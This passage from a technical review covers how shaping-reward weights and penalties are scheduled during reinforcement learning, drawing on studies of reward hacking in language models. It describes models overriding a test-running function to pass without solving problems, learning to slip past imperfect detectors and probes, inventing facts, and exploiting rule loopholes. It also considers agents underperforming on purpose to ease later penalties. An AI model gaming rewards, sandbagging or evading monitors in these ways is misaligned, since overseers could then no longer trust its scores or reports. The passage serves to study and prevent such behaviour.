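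### Could an agent hold the measure down?

If good performance brings a heavier penalty, an agent might do better by performing badly. This incentive looks large in theory under Su and Cardie's rule. Suppose each batch contains 256 answers of 5,000 tokens, and the model deliberately gets one question wrong. Measured accuracy falls by 1/256, which lowers the next weight by about 0.000004. This reduces the penalty on each answer in the next batch by about 0.02 points, or 5 points in total, while the deliberate mistake loses only 1 point.

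The usual learning algorithms give the model no credit for this saving. GRPO compares an answer with the others in its group, all scored at the same weight, and a deliberate mistake scores lower than a correct answer. The saving comes later and applies equally to right and wrong answers, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. GRPO-λ adjusts the length penalty within the same batch, where one more wrong answer can lower a group's rank and exempt it from the penalty. But the wrong answer still scores 0 while the correct answers in its group score 1, so the update discourages it.

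An agent does have an incentive to stall when progress changes its reward within an episode. In another version of the gripper test, An and colleagues dropped the rewards of completed stages to their minimum. The robot never got past stage 1, because moving on meant giving up a reward it could already earn for one it had not yet learned to earn. Pairs of robots learning to carry the box also stayed for a while in the stage before the target. They could bring the box to the target but not yet lower it, so reaching the target ended one source of reward without opening another. By the definition used earlier, these are flaws in a reward that depends on the current state, because the robots avoided the next stage due to its reward in the same episode and did not need to influence any later weight.

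None of the experiments on adaptive weights described here reports an agent that failed on purpose to make its later rewards easier to earn. But none was designed to detect this, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The argument from credit assignment is stronger, but it holds only if the algorithm scores each episode separately. If the training objective added up rewards over several episodes, with the weight changing between them, deliberate failure could earn credit. A model that understood the rule and considered later training when choosing its answers could also underperform on purpose, even if no reward had taught it to.

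## Adding penalties when shortcuts appear

A designer can decide before training to track accuracy or answer length, but cannot choose a measure for a shortcut that nobody has foreseen. A person or program therefore has to review the agent's behavior during training. The reviewer samples recent attempts, describes a suspected shortcut and tests whether a penalty for it would catch the bad attempts without catching good ones. If so, the reviewer adds the penalty, then removes it when the agent no longer triggers it. Each penalty is thus a shaping term whose weight is zero before it is added and after it is removed.

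### How Dynalize writes its penalties

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automate this loop in a method called Dynalize. They trained a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient and, in a separate run, to write short stories. No program can check such answers, so the main reward $R$ is the score of a preference model. The training reward is

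$$R'_k = R - 0.5\,n_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of active penalties that the answer triggers at step $k$.

Each training step uses 512 answers, 16 to each of 32 prompts. Every five steps, a larger language model, GLM 5.2, reads two answers to each of 16 prompts, with their scores and a label for whether each beat its group's average. It looks for flaws in the higher-scoring answers, because training already discourages whatever the lower-scoring ones do. For each flaw, it writes a short description that a judge can check against a single answer, and cites examples.

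The program keeps a candidate only if the examples come from at least two prompts and no active penalty covers the behaviour. It adds at most one penalty at a time. A smaller model then judges every answer against all the active penalties, and the program retires a penalty when none of the sampled answers in a step triggers it. Proposals run in the background, so training doesn't wait for them.

Dynalize skips most of the testing stage. It checks that a candidate has examples and is new, but it does not test the penalty on a copy of the model or measure how often the judge flags good answers.

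The method also cannot respond to a shortcut until it has spread. If 1 per cent of answers contain the shortcut, whatever the prompt, a sample of 32 answers has only a 4 per cent chance of showing it under two different prompts. The chance rises to 47 per cent when 5 per cent of answers contain the shortcut, and to 84 per cent at 10 per cent. Repeated sampling helps, but Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot prevent a shortcut before it appears in the model's output.

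### Counselling and stories

The counselling run added 20 penalties between steps 5 and 187. The earliest targeted replies that credit patients with insights they have not expressed. Later ones targeted replies that ask several questions at once (step 37), open with conversational filler (step 47) or offer a menu of options (step 97). The story run added 15. One, against excessive length, was added at step 25 and again at step 45 with a new description.

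Rare behaviours disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, and the program then removed their penalties. The most common behaviours became much rarer but never disappeared, so the program kept their penalties. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that opening.

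The check for overlapping penalties missed some. Five of the 20 counselling penalties target replies that explain at length why an exercise works or why a symptom matters. If all five were active at once, one such reply could lose 2.5 points instead of 0.5.

Baldo and colleagues tested both counselling models on 1,000 held-out conversations at the end of training. Over 90 per cent of replies from the model trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 behaviours, with more than four per reply on average. The Dynalize model averaged fewer than two. The judge that scored these replies also supplied the penalties during training, so the result mainly confirms that the model learned to satisfy that judge. External benchmarks are a better test of quality. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench rates stories from 0 to 100.

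| | Preference model only | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling, average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
| Stories, best checkpoint | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories, average over steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |

The models trained without penalties earned higher preference scores late in training even as their benchmark scores fell. Stopping those runs at their best checkpoint would have recovered 0.30 of the 0.45-point difference in counselling and 2.9 of the 4.8-point difference in stories, but a designer would need a trustworthy benchmark to know when to stop. About half of the late gain in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers how natural and unformulaic the replies are.

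GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also graded the benchmarks. When two other models graded the same counselling conversations, the late gaps were 0.46 and 0.64 points, so the result doesn't depend on which model grades. Uncertainty between training runs is a bigger concern. Baldo and colleagues give 95 per cent intervals for how often the behaviours occur, calculated by resampling prompts, but none for the benchmark scores, and the counselling comparison uses only one run per method.

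They also tried to repair the preference model by adding about 15,000 pairs of answers illustrating the discovered behaviours to its 30,000 original training examples. They then trained the counselling model again. MindEval scores still rose and then fell while the preference score kept climbing. Dynalize found 15 penalties in this run, which they call mostly different from the earlier ones. Judging by the descriptions, though, at least six closely resemble earlier penalties, including those for stacked questions and for repeating the patient's words. The repair apparently left some known shortcuts in place and others still to be found.

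### A benchmark with a known loophole

Preference scores make it hard to establish whether an answer is a shortcut. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a coding environment in which a program can detect shortcuts. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems, about 20 per cent of which it could initially solve. Code that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned another 3. The prompt mentioned the name of the function that runs the tests. If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one, so code that didn't solve the problem could earn the full 3.5 points.

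Each setting had ten runs of 400 steps, with the training data in a different order each time. Wong and colleagues count a run as hacked if exploits outnumber correct answers or if the success rate falls below half its original level. All ten runs without a detector counted as hacked. So did most runs with a penalty, whether the detector was a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) or a second language model acting as judge.

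A variant of the break-even rate shows how strong such a penalty has to be. Suppose it is $w$ times the 3 points for passing, and the detector catches a share $c$ of hacks but also flags a share $f$ of honest answers. A hack then earns $3.5 - 3wc$ on average. An honest attempt that compiles and succeeds with probability $p$ earns $0.5 + 3p - 3wf$. Honest coding scores higher if

$$p > 1 - w(c - f)$$

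The table gives this break-even success rate for detectors that make random errors equally often on hacks and on honest answers.

| Penalty, relative to the reward for passing | 90% accurate | 70% accurate | 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 20% | 100% |

If a detector is right only half the time, penalizing the hacks it flags doesn't help, however large the penalty. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90 per cent accurate detector and a penalty equal to the reward for passing, a hack was worth 0.8 points. An honest attempt was worth about 1.25 points, because the model could solve around 35 per cent of the problems by the time hacking usually began to rise quickly.

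Researchers simulated imperfect detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. At 70 and 90 per cent accuracy, the simulated detectors suppressed hacking at least as well as real detectors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. When errors are random, every version of a hack has the same chance of being penalised. A real detector may consistently miss one version, which then keeps its full reward. A penalty based on a detector can therefore teach the agent to evade detection instead of giving up the shortcut.

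For this reason, accuracy before training is a poor guide to accuracy during training. In the first three runs with one judge, its accuracy fell by 43 per cent during training. If a detector flags 5 per cent of honest answers and its catch rate falls from 90 to 45 per cent, the break-even success rate with a penalty weight of 1 rises from 15 to 60 per cent. More capable judges scored about the same before training but tended to lose less accuracy. The model trained with the best of them solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems, compared with 12.7 per cent for the model trained with the original judge.

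### Penalising or discarding

A designer can also discard flagged attempts from the update. This avoids training the model away from honest answers that the detector flagged by mistake, but it also doesn't train the model to avoid the hack. Suppose 16 attempts at a problem contain six honest failures and ten hacks, of which the detector catches nine. If the program discards those nine and calculates the advantages from the rest, the remaining hack gets +2.45 and each honest failure gets −0.41, so the update reinforces hacking.

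A penalty of 3 points lowers the reward for caught hacks only to 0.5 points, the same as for an honest failure. The missed hack gets an advantage of +3.87 and every other attempt gets −0.26, so the ten hacks' advantages still add up to +1.55. With a penalty of 6 points, the caught hacks get −0.82, the missed one gets +2.45 and the honest failures get +0.82. The hacks' total is then −4.90, so the update discourages hacking even though the detector missed one.

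The experimental results are broadly consistent with this arithmetic. Stronger and more frequent penalties prevented more hacking, while light or infrequent ones had no effect. But with a penalty of double weight that rose with the detector's score, 40 per cent of runs ended up producing only incorrect answers. The model had come to learn mainly from the penalty. Discarding attempts flagged by a judge brought no benefit. Wong and colleagues recommend discarding flagged attempts when the detector is a probe, because this did not teach the model to hide its hacks from the probe, although some hacks still got through.

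Combining several changes worked better in two other environments. In one, a model answering medical questions could earn partial credit by agreeing with the patient's wrong diagnosis. This behaviour fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole when training combined a more sensitive detector, easier problems and either a stronger judge or discarding in place of a probe penalty. In the other, a model could score well on biographies by inventing facts. A stronger, more sensitive judge was critical, while the probe helped little because it caught only about 30 per cent of the invented facts that emerged in training.

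### How much the runs varied

In the coding environment, easier problems reduced hacking even without a detector. When the model could initially solve 49 per cent of the problems, six of ten runs hacked, compared with all ten on the standard set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on easy problems to 800 steps changed little, so the runs without hacking had not simply been stopped too early.

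Even ten runs per setting leave some doubt. If difficulty made no difference and 16 of the 20 runs would have hacked anyway, all four clean runs would land in the easier group about 4 per cent of the time. Three runs per setting would be far too few. If the true hacking rate were 60 per cent, all three would hack 22 per cent of the time and all three would stay clean 6 per cent of the time, so more than a quarter of such tests would be unanimous and misleading. Dynalize's single runs need replication for the same reason, though the behaviours it penalised were gradual habits, which may vary less between runs than the sudden discovery of a loophole.

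### Larger penalties, more loopholes

Raising a penalty's weight does not help if the shortcut avoids whatever triggers the penalty. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models in simulated rule systems. Of these systems, 32 reconstruct real regulations with loopholes that were later closed. The model writes a plan, and a simulator scores the outcome. In a social media environment, for example, a plan earns a point per thousand views but loses 10 points if the platform removes the content and 100 if it suspends the account.

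Liu and colleagues multiplied only the deductions, by factors from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the model's first successful loophole but had little effect on the share of known loopholes it found. The model still found most of them at a factor of 20.

This result is less surprising because a plan that never gets the account suspended loses nothing, whether the penalty for suspension is 100 points or 2,000. The training program also converts scores into ranks within each group, so a larger deduction affects the reward only if it changes the order of the plans. The sweep therefore does not test a heavier penalty on the loophole itself.

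After each training iteration, the program also turns every successful loophole into a written rule, and any later plan that breaks the rule scores zero. When Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 iterations in five environments, the model found between 12 and 65 loopholes in each. In most environments, the highest score came early, so the rules may have limited what later loopholes could earn. But later plans often used the same exploit while obeying the wording of the rules, because many rules addressed a visible feature of a plan rather than the mechanism behind it.

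Restricting the model's search also had a modest effect. In three environments, the strongest of several changes to the training settings was making the model's output less random, which lowered the share of known loopholes the model found from 70 to 57 per cent. It did this partly by reducing the variety that the model also needs to find legitimate plans.

The number of shortcuts probably matters more than the size of the penalty. In the coding environment, a designer who knows about the loophole can close it by hiding or changing the function's name, which is safer than penalising its use. Regulations and preference models have many loopholes, so closing one still leaves the agent the next most rewarding one.

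### Removing a shortcut that the agent has learned

Dynalize shows that training can greatly reduce a learned habit. Shortcuts sometimes also fade without a new penalty. In many of the driving agents, the habit of waiting through green lights faded this way, though not completely.

A shortcut is harder to remove once it has displaced every alternative. If every attempt in a group uses it, a penalty lowers all their scores equally, and subtracting the group's mean score cancels the penalty. If each of 16 attempts independently has a 60 per cent chance of using the shortcut, almost every group includes at least one attempt without it. The share of groups with no such attempt is 7 per cent when the chance is 85 per cent, and 85 per cent when the chance is 99 per cent. Late in the story run without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. If a penalty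 for the word had been added then, few stories would have avoided it.

The agent may also have lost the skill that the shortcut replaced. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic puzzles that the models could solve honestly or pass by changing the puzzle or its test. Some models abandoned correct solutions as hacking spread. The penalty has to be larger when the model is less able to succeed honestly. With a perfect detector, the break-even condition becomes $p > 1 - w$, where $p$ is the penalty as a fraction of the reward for success and $w$ is the honest success rate. A penalty of half the reward is enough while the model solves more than 50 per cent of the puzzles honestly. If that rate drops to 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 90 per cent of the reward.

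These are reasons to penalise a shortcut early, while clean attempts are common and the agent still has its skills. But starting early is not enough, since most of the coding runs hacked despite a penalty from the first step. Early penalties can also suppress harmless behaviour, such as an occasional "Okay" in a counselling conversation, which becomes a problem only when most replies begin with it. None of these experiments compares different starting points for the same penalty in the same run, so they do not show how much starting early helps.

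How early a penalty can start also depends on what counts as the shortcut. *SimHack* (2026), which uses a similar coding loophole, counts any answer that overrides the tests as a hack, even if its code is correct. A penalty based on this definition can discourage tampering before the model relies on it to pass wrong answers, but it also takes points from working solutions.

The first chance to remove a shortcut may come before reinforcement learning begins. Khalifa and colleagues first trained some of their models on about 15,600 example solutions written by a stronger model. They kept only examples that passed the tests, but roughly 1.2 per cent had passed by cheating. Two of eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning without these examples. Two others did so only when trained on the examples first. They hardly cheated when reinforcement learning began, but were cheating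 in over 96 per cent of answers by the final evaluation. Other models, including one with eight billion parameters, did not show this change.

In a further experiment, the researchers held the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that contained cheating. Hacking started later when the share was 5 per cent than when it was 10 or 20 per cent, and in two of three models it levelled off at a lower rate. The initial filter could not catch the cheating because it used the same flawed test as the training reward. For these puzzles, checking the arithmetic directly would have identified every false solution before the models learned from it.

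## Choosing a schedule

A designer faces the same few decisions whether a scheduled term is meant to help an untrained agent or to stop a shortcut, and can err in either direction on most of them.

| Decision | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Which terms to schedule | None: a bonus that helped at first goes on distorting the finished policy | All: several weights change at once, and nobody can tell which change caused a failure |
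| Order | Penalties before skills: the agent stops trying | Skills long before penalties: the agent practises habits it must later unlearn |
| Starting weight of a bonus | Too low: the agent never practises the behaviour | Too high: the agent collects the bonus and neglects the task |
| Final weight of a penalty | Too low: the agent ignores it | Too high: the agent gives up |
| Switching point | Too early: the agent has no successes for the task reward to reinforce | Too late: a shortcut has displaced every alternative |
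| Speed of change | Too fast: the critic's outdated estimates push the policy the wrong way | Too slow: the agent spends most of the run on a reward that nobody wants it to maximise |

### A driving schedule set by hand

In *CORAL*, Saleem and Kim (2026) made all these decisions by hand and published the numbers. They used PPO to train a car in the CARLA simulator to follow a planned route, with traffic lights but no other traffic. Training ran for 500,000 steps in five stages. At each new stage, the routes became longer, episodes ended after fewer mistakes, and the weights of five rewards changed.

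| Stage | First step | Route | Progress | Route following | Safe speed | Smoothness | Traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10–20 m | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 60,000 | 20–40 m | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 150,000 | 40–70 m | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 250,000 | 70–100 m | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 350,000 | 100–150 m | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

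Going by the published formulas, the order might matter because parking loses points at the first-stage weights but earns them at the final weights. A car parked on its route and facing the right way earns the full route-following reward of 1 at every step, while the progress reward includes an idling penalty that grows to 1. With that full penalty, parking scores 0.20 − 1.00 = −0.80 per step at the first-stage weights and 1.00 − 0.75 = +0.25 at the final weights. Driving well earns about 2.6 per step at the final weights, but a beginner who tries to drive risks losing 60 points in a crash. An agent that started with the final weights could therefore learn to stay parked, much as the Roach agents did.

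To find out what the schedule contributed, Saleem and Kim trained four agents and tested each on the same 100 full-length routes. To switch off half of the schedule, they kept everything that half controls at its final-stage value from the first step. The table gives the share of routes each agent completed successfully.

| | Routes lengthen by stage | Full-length routes throughout |
|---|---|---|
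| Reward changes by stage | 99% | 90% |
| Final reward throughout | 72% | 55% |

The changing reward added 27 points in one comparison and 35 in the other. Lack of practice doesn't explain the worst result, because the agent that got it trained on the final task for all 500,000 steps, while the agent with the full schedule trained on that task for only 150,000.

Each figure comes from a single training run. Saleem and Kim also trained agents with the full schedule and different amounts of laser-sensor input, and those reached 96, 98 and 100 per cent. This indirectly suggests that the full schedule works fairly reliably, but nobody knows how much results would vary between runs without it.

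The ablation supports changing the reward during training instead of using its final form from the start, but it does not support the particular weights. Switching off the reward schedule also froze the base driving speed, which otherwise rises from 4.0 to 6.5 metres per second, and a multiplier on the arrival bonus, which otherwise rises from 1 to 2.6. No run used a constant reward between the first and final versions, which might have avoided the parking problem without a schedule. Parking cannot fully explain the results, since the agent with neither schedule still covered 87 per cent of the route on average. Saleem and Kim did not vary the order of the terms, the switching points or the speed of change. They fixed the switching points to keep the curriculum the same in every run, and acknowledge that fixed points cannot adapt to how quickly the agent masters each stage.

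The final weights may also be wrong for traffic lights. In tests across eight simulated towns, the finished policy ran 347 of the 986 red lights it met. The penalty for running a red light is 8 points, while the bonus for completing a 125-metre route at the final stage is 1,300. Suppose the car is 100 steps from its destination and would have to wait 200 steps for the light to change. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, the arrival bonus is worth 476 points if the car drives on and 64 if it waits. The car also receives rewards while waiting, including one for stopping correctly, but the published constants omit its size. That reward would have to be several points on every step of the wait to make up the difference. It presumably has some effect, since the car stopped at most red lights. Raising the weight of the penalty would barely help, because the program clips each step's reward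 to between −10 and 10.

### Letting an outer loop choose

The CORAL schedule has 25 weights and four switching points. Trying three values of each in every combination would take about 69 trillion runs. Changing one number at a time would take 58 runs but miss any interaction between the numbers.

Automatic methods look for weights under which ordinary training produces a policy that does well on the task reward. In symbols, the outer problem is

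$$\max_{\phi}\; J_R\bigl(\theta^*(\phi)\bigr) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_{\theta}\; J_{R + w_\phi F}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\phi$ for the parameters of the shaping weight $w_\phi$, and $J_R(\theta)$ for the policy's average return under the task reward. The inner problem, on the right, is training with a shaped reward. The outer problem scores a shaping weight only by the task reward of the resulting policy. A bonus that leads the walking robot to pace would therefore score badly, even if the robot collected a lot of the bonus.

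This objective cannot guide the search if every policy it tries earns zero task reward, because all weights then score the same. The agent must succeed occasionally, or the designer must supply an outer measure that distinguishes between failures.

Population-based training trains many agents at once, each with its own shaping weights. With 20 agents, for example, the program could measure their task rewards after every million steps and replace the five worst agents with copies of the five best. Each copy inherits the trained network and the shaping weights, and the program multiplies its shaping weights by a random factor, such as 0.8 or 1.2, before training resumes. By the end, the best agent's network has usually trained under a series of different shaping weights, so the search has produced a schedule rather than a constant. The search takes 20 times the computation of a single run,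 but little more time if there are enough machines.

The best-known example is from Jaderberg and colleagues (2019). Their method learned rewards for important events in a capture-the-flag version of the video game Quake III, and its agents reached human-level performance, according to *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020).

Frequent comparisons favour weights that bring quick gains. In the Manufactoria experiments, a search that compared agents every 50 updates would have had almost no evidence for choosing between them during the long plateau after the reward switch, and might have replaced the agent that was about to succeed.

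### Calculating which way to move a weight

Two-level optimisation can find a better weight without a separate run for each guess. In one of the methods that Hu and colleagues propose, the agent first makes an ordinary update on the shaped reward. The program then calculates how the update would have differed if the shaping weight had been slightly larger. Finally, it estimates whether that difference would have raised the task reward, and adjusts the weight accordingly. For a single weight, the calculation reduces to

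$$\frac{dJ_R}{dw} \approx \alpha\, g_R \cdot g_F$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $g_F$ is the direction in which the shaping rewards push the policy's parameters, and $g_R$ is the direction that raises the task return. For a policy with two parameters, $g_R$ might be (0.2, 0.1). If $g_F$ is (1, −1), the product is +0.1 and the weight rises. If $g_F$ is (−1, 1), the product is −0.1 and the weight falls. The weight thus grows as long as the shaping term and the task reward pull in the same direction.

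This calculation has a weakness because it accounts for only the next update. In the earlier delegation example, the bonus lowered the success rate at first and helped after practice, so this method would remove the bonus too soon. Hu and colleagues also tested a version that accounts for the effects of earlier updates, but it takes more computation. In the basic version, the extra computation per update is proportional to $N(n+m)$ for a batch of $N$ samples, a policy with $n$ parameters and a weight function with $m$.

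The experiments used a simulated cart that has to keep a pole balanced for up to 200 steps, with 20 runs per setting. One test used a deliberately harmful shaping term that penalised the agent for pushing the pole upright. Agents that simply added this term to the task reward performed poorly throughout. When agents could vary the pushing force continuously, the two methods that calculate the effect of an update kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to the result without any shaping. They had learned negative weights for the shaping term, which turned the penalty into a bonus.

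Hu and colleagues also tested a version that gives each state its own weight. Agents learned faster with a single weight for the whole task when the shaping term was entirely helpful or entirely harmful. Separate weights did better when the term helped while the pole leaned one way and hurt while it leaned the other. A designer with no reason to expect such a mixture should therefore start with a single weight.

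Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, assume that the inner training has converged, which avoids looking only one update ahead. At convergence, the average update is zero. If the reward then changes slightly, the policy has to move to wherever the new average update is zero, and calculus gives the size and direction of that move without retracing the training run. Computation and memory grow in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas a method that records the whole path of training needs more of both with every inner update. The drawback is the assumption of convergence, since designers often stop training a large model well before it converges.

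If the agent can eventually learn without the shaping term, ignoring the term may score as well as using it. Gupta and colleagues therefore optimise the inner discount factor too, and subtract a small multiple of it from the outer objective. This favours rewards that work even when the agent hardly looks ahead, which are generally those that quickly show whether an action was good.

On their version of the pole task, where the maximum score is 500, the learned reward scored slightly lower than simple addition when the shaping term was helpful (487 versus 499), but much higher when it was misleading (476 versus 9). They also trained a simulated running robot with a penalty for effort. When they multiplied that penalty by four, only the agents with learned rewards made progress.

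Both papers use simulated control tasks in which a program calculates the task reward. The outer loop takes more work when people judge the behaviour instead. *PARL* (2023), which treats learning from human feedback as a two-level problem, points out that the data for the outer objective depend on the policy the inner loop produces. Changing the weights changes what the agent does, so the designer needs people to judge the new behaviour and can't simply reuse their old judgements.

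### Teachers and generated code

In a teacher-student scheme, a second program, the teacher, sets the weights. It measures the student's performance, chooses weights for the next block of training, and then measures performance again. The teacher can learn its rule from experience, whereas a designer writes the feedback rules described earlier in advance. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues that adjusts weights to the student's changing ability. They report better results than with manually designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle.

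A teacher learns slowly. If it chooses new weights every 10,000 steps of a 500,000-step run, it makes only 50 decisions, and the effect of each one depends on all the earlier ones. Learning a good rule may therefore take many student runs, which is worthwhile mainly if the teacher can then guide further students on similar tasks.

Language models can rewrite the reward. In Eureka, a 2024 system by Ma and colleagues, a language model writes several reward functions as code. The system trains an agent with each one and measures its performance on the task, and the language model uses the results to write better candidates for the next round. Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, writes reward code from a description of the environment and refines it using feedback. A search with 16 candidates in each of five rounds takes 80 training runs. Bahrpeyma rates the computation these methods need as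 very high, compared with high for two-level optimisation, but these ratings are his qualitative judgements, not measurements.

Shorter runs would save money, but he warns that they make the choice sensitive to random seeds. They also favour rewards that bring quick early gains, as frequent comparisons do in population-based training. The generated code can contain badly scaled terms or loops that an agent can exploit, so someone still has to check it. The language model changes the code between runs, so the result is a schedule only if the code is allowed to use the training step as an input.

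### Keeping the final test separate

An outer loop can overfit the measure it selects on. Suppose a designer compares 20 schedules that all have a true success rate of 60 per cent, testing each in 100 episodes. Each result has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the best of the 20 will score about 69 per cent on average by chance. The same agent would average 60 per cent on 100 new episodes. Differences between training runs inflate the winner's score further. Retesting the same agent on new episodes doesn't correct for those differences, so the designer has to train new agents with the chosen schedule.

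Fresh data cannot fix a flawed measure either. In the coding environment where a model could replace the function that tests its answers, an outer loop that selected weights by the number of tests passed would favour whichever schedule led to the loophole soonest. The final test would need to check the code in a different way. Bahrpeyma recommends comparing the training measure with an external one throughout training. In the experiments by Hu, Gupta and their colleagues, the reported score is essentially the quantity that the outer loop maximises. Their results show that the search can overcome a bad shaping term, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the task reward itself is bad.

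### An order of work

Practical advice on schedules comes partly from experiments and partly from experience. Lee's course notes, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), are an example of advice from experience. A language model helped draft them, and they cite no experiments for their advice on reward curricula. The following procedure draws on both experiments and experience.

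1. Set aside a final test, then train on the task reward alone with several random seeds. Starting from the task objective is Lee's advice, and so a matter of judgement, but there is evidence that unnecessary terms do harm, such as the tiny bonus that lowered success in MysteryPath.

2. If training fails, find out how. Count how often the agent succeeds, record each reward separately and watch some attempts. An agent that never succeeds needs a different remedy from one that has stopped trying or found a loophole. The evidence for looking beyond the total reward is strong, since that total rose while language models learned to refuse every question.

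3. Look for a repair that needs no schedule, such as closing the loophole, supplying easier problems or changing the learning algorithm. Each of these has worked in at least one experiment, but trying them before a schedule is a judgement about which is simpler to get right.

4. Add one term aimed at the failure, and use break-even arithmetic to choose its weight. The arithmetic follows from the definition of the reward, and several experiments fit it. Adding a single term at a time is common sense and has no direct test behind it.

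5. Tie the switching point to a measured success rate if the measurement is reliable, and otherwise to a step number. The differences in speed between runs favour the success rate, but no experiment described here compares the two kinds of switch with everything else equal, so the preference is still a judgement.

6. Change the weight between episodes, and do so gradually if the learner has a critic. The mathematics supports both, while experiments on abrupt changes give mixed results. Lower a temporary term all the way to zero, which the arithmetic of GRPO makes especially important.

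7. Measure the task reward throughout, and keep training well past the last change. Lee recommends the first on grounds of experience. The second has evidence behind it, from the delayed success on Manufactoria and the late collapses under length penalties.

8. Automate the choice only if several weights remain uncertain and there is a trustworthy measure to select on. This is a judgement about cost. The evidence that two-level methods can rescue a bad shaping term comes from small simulated tasks, and hand-set weights did slightly better in one of them when the term was already good.

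9. Train new agents with the chosen schedule and run the final test once. If the result prompts another change to the schedule, that test has become part of the selection, and the next version needs a new one. The reason is statistical and applies however the designer chose the weights.

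## Testing whether a schedule works

The training reward can't show whether a schedule works, because its formula changes during the run. Suppose an agent collects a bonus of 0.9 per episode, before weighting, throughout training. The weight on that bonus falls from 1 to 0 while the success rate rises from 10 to 70 per cent. If each success adds 1 to the reward, the average training reward falls from 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.00 to 0.70, although the agent succeeds seven times as often. Fading out a penalty raises the curve even if the agent learns nothing.

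### One measure for the whole run

A designer can avoid this problem by saving checkpoints of the agent at regular intervals and scoring each one on the task reward alone, with the same test episodes and time limit. A second chart should show each shaping term without its weight, because the weighted bonus ends at zero whether or not the agent keeps up the behaviour. In the example, the unweighted bonus stays at 0.9, so the agent kept the habit while also learning the task.

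*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) scored its checkpoints in this way. The study trained language model agents to gain administrator rights on Linux test machines, using four versions of the reward for 1,000 steps each, and tested them every 100 steps on 100 runs in held-out scenarios. Success in training stayed high, but held-out success fell under all four rewards. It fell most, from 90 to 75 per cent, when the reward included a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds. That bonus favoured a shortcut in which agents tried familiar exploits before they had evidence that these would work.

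The best checkpoint's score is partly luck, as with the best of 20 schedules in the earlier example. With ten equally good checkpoints tested on 100 runs each, luck could explain a drop of about five points from the best checkpoint to the last, but probably not a drop of 15. At step 1,000, the round bonus lowered success by 8 points in each of two comparisons. Each difference has a standard error of 5 or 6 points from the test runs alone, so their agreement is more convincing than either result by itself.

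A schedule that never reaches its difficult part can also score well on a measure that covers only the task. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), simulated robots first learned from a base reward for the task and later from a fuller reward that also covered how they behaved. Two automatic rules for starting the second phase achieved the highest base rewards, but only because they never started it in one environment, which simulated a swimming fish. If the finished agent has to avoid a penalty, the test must report both its success rate and how often it incurs that penalty.

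### Controls for a schedule

A good score on a fixed measure shows that the agent is competent, but the schedule may have contributed little to that competence. Each control below keeps most of the training the same and changes one feature of the weights.

| Control | What a win for the schedule rules out |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | The agent would have learned as well without the added terms |
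| Final weights from the start | The earlier weights contributed nothing |
| Constant weight equal to the schedule's average | Only the total amount of shaping mattered |
| Same weights in reverse order | Any change over time would have done as well |
| Same change, earlier or later | The timing made no difference |

The first two controls are identical when the schedule fades a bonus to zero, because both train without the bonus. They differ when the schedule delays a penalty, because one omits the penalty and the other applies it from the first update.

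Comparing a schedule only with its starting value can make the schedule look useful when its final value, held fixed throughout, would have done as well. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) gives an example from training image generators, where the schedule changes a setting that weights the steps of the generation process. On one reward, moving the setting from −2 to 0 gave a best score of 0.642, averaged over three runs. This beat a fixed −2, which scored 0.602, but not a fixed 0, which scored 0.654. Moving the setting from −2 to +1 scored 0.690, higher than fixed values of −2, 0 or +1, so changing the setting probably did help in that case.

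Without a control that holds a bonus constant at the schedule's average weight, it is hard to tell whether fading the bonus helped or simply using less of it did. *AlphaSAGE* (2025), a method for finding formulas that predict share prices, fades out two of its reward terms. Linear decay gave the best results, exponential decay was close behind, and constant weights did worse. But the constant version presumably applied more of these terms in total than either decaying version, and a lower constant weight might have done as well as decay.

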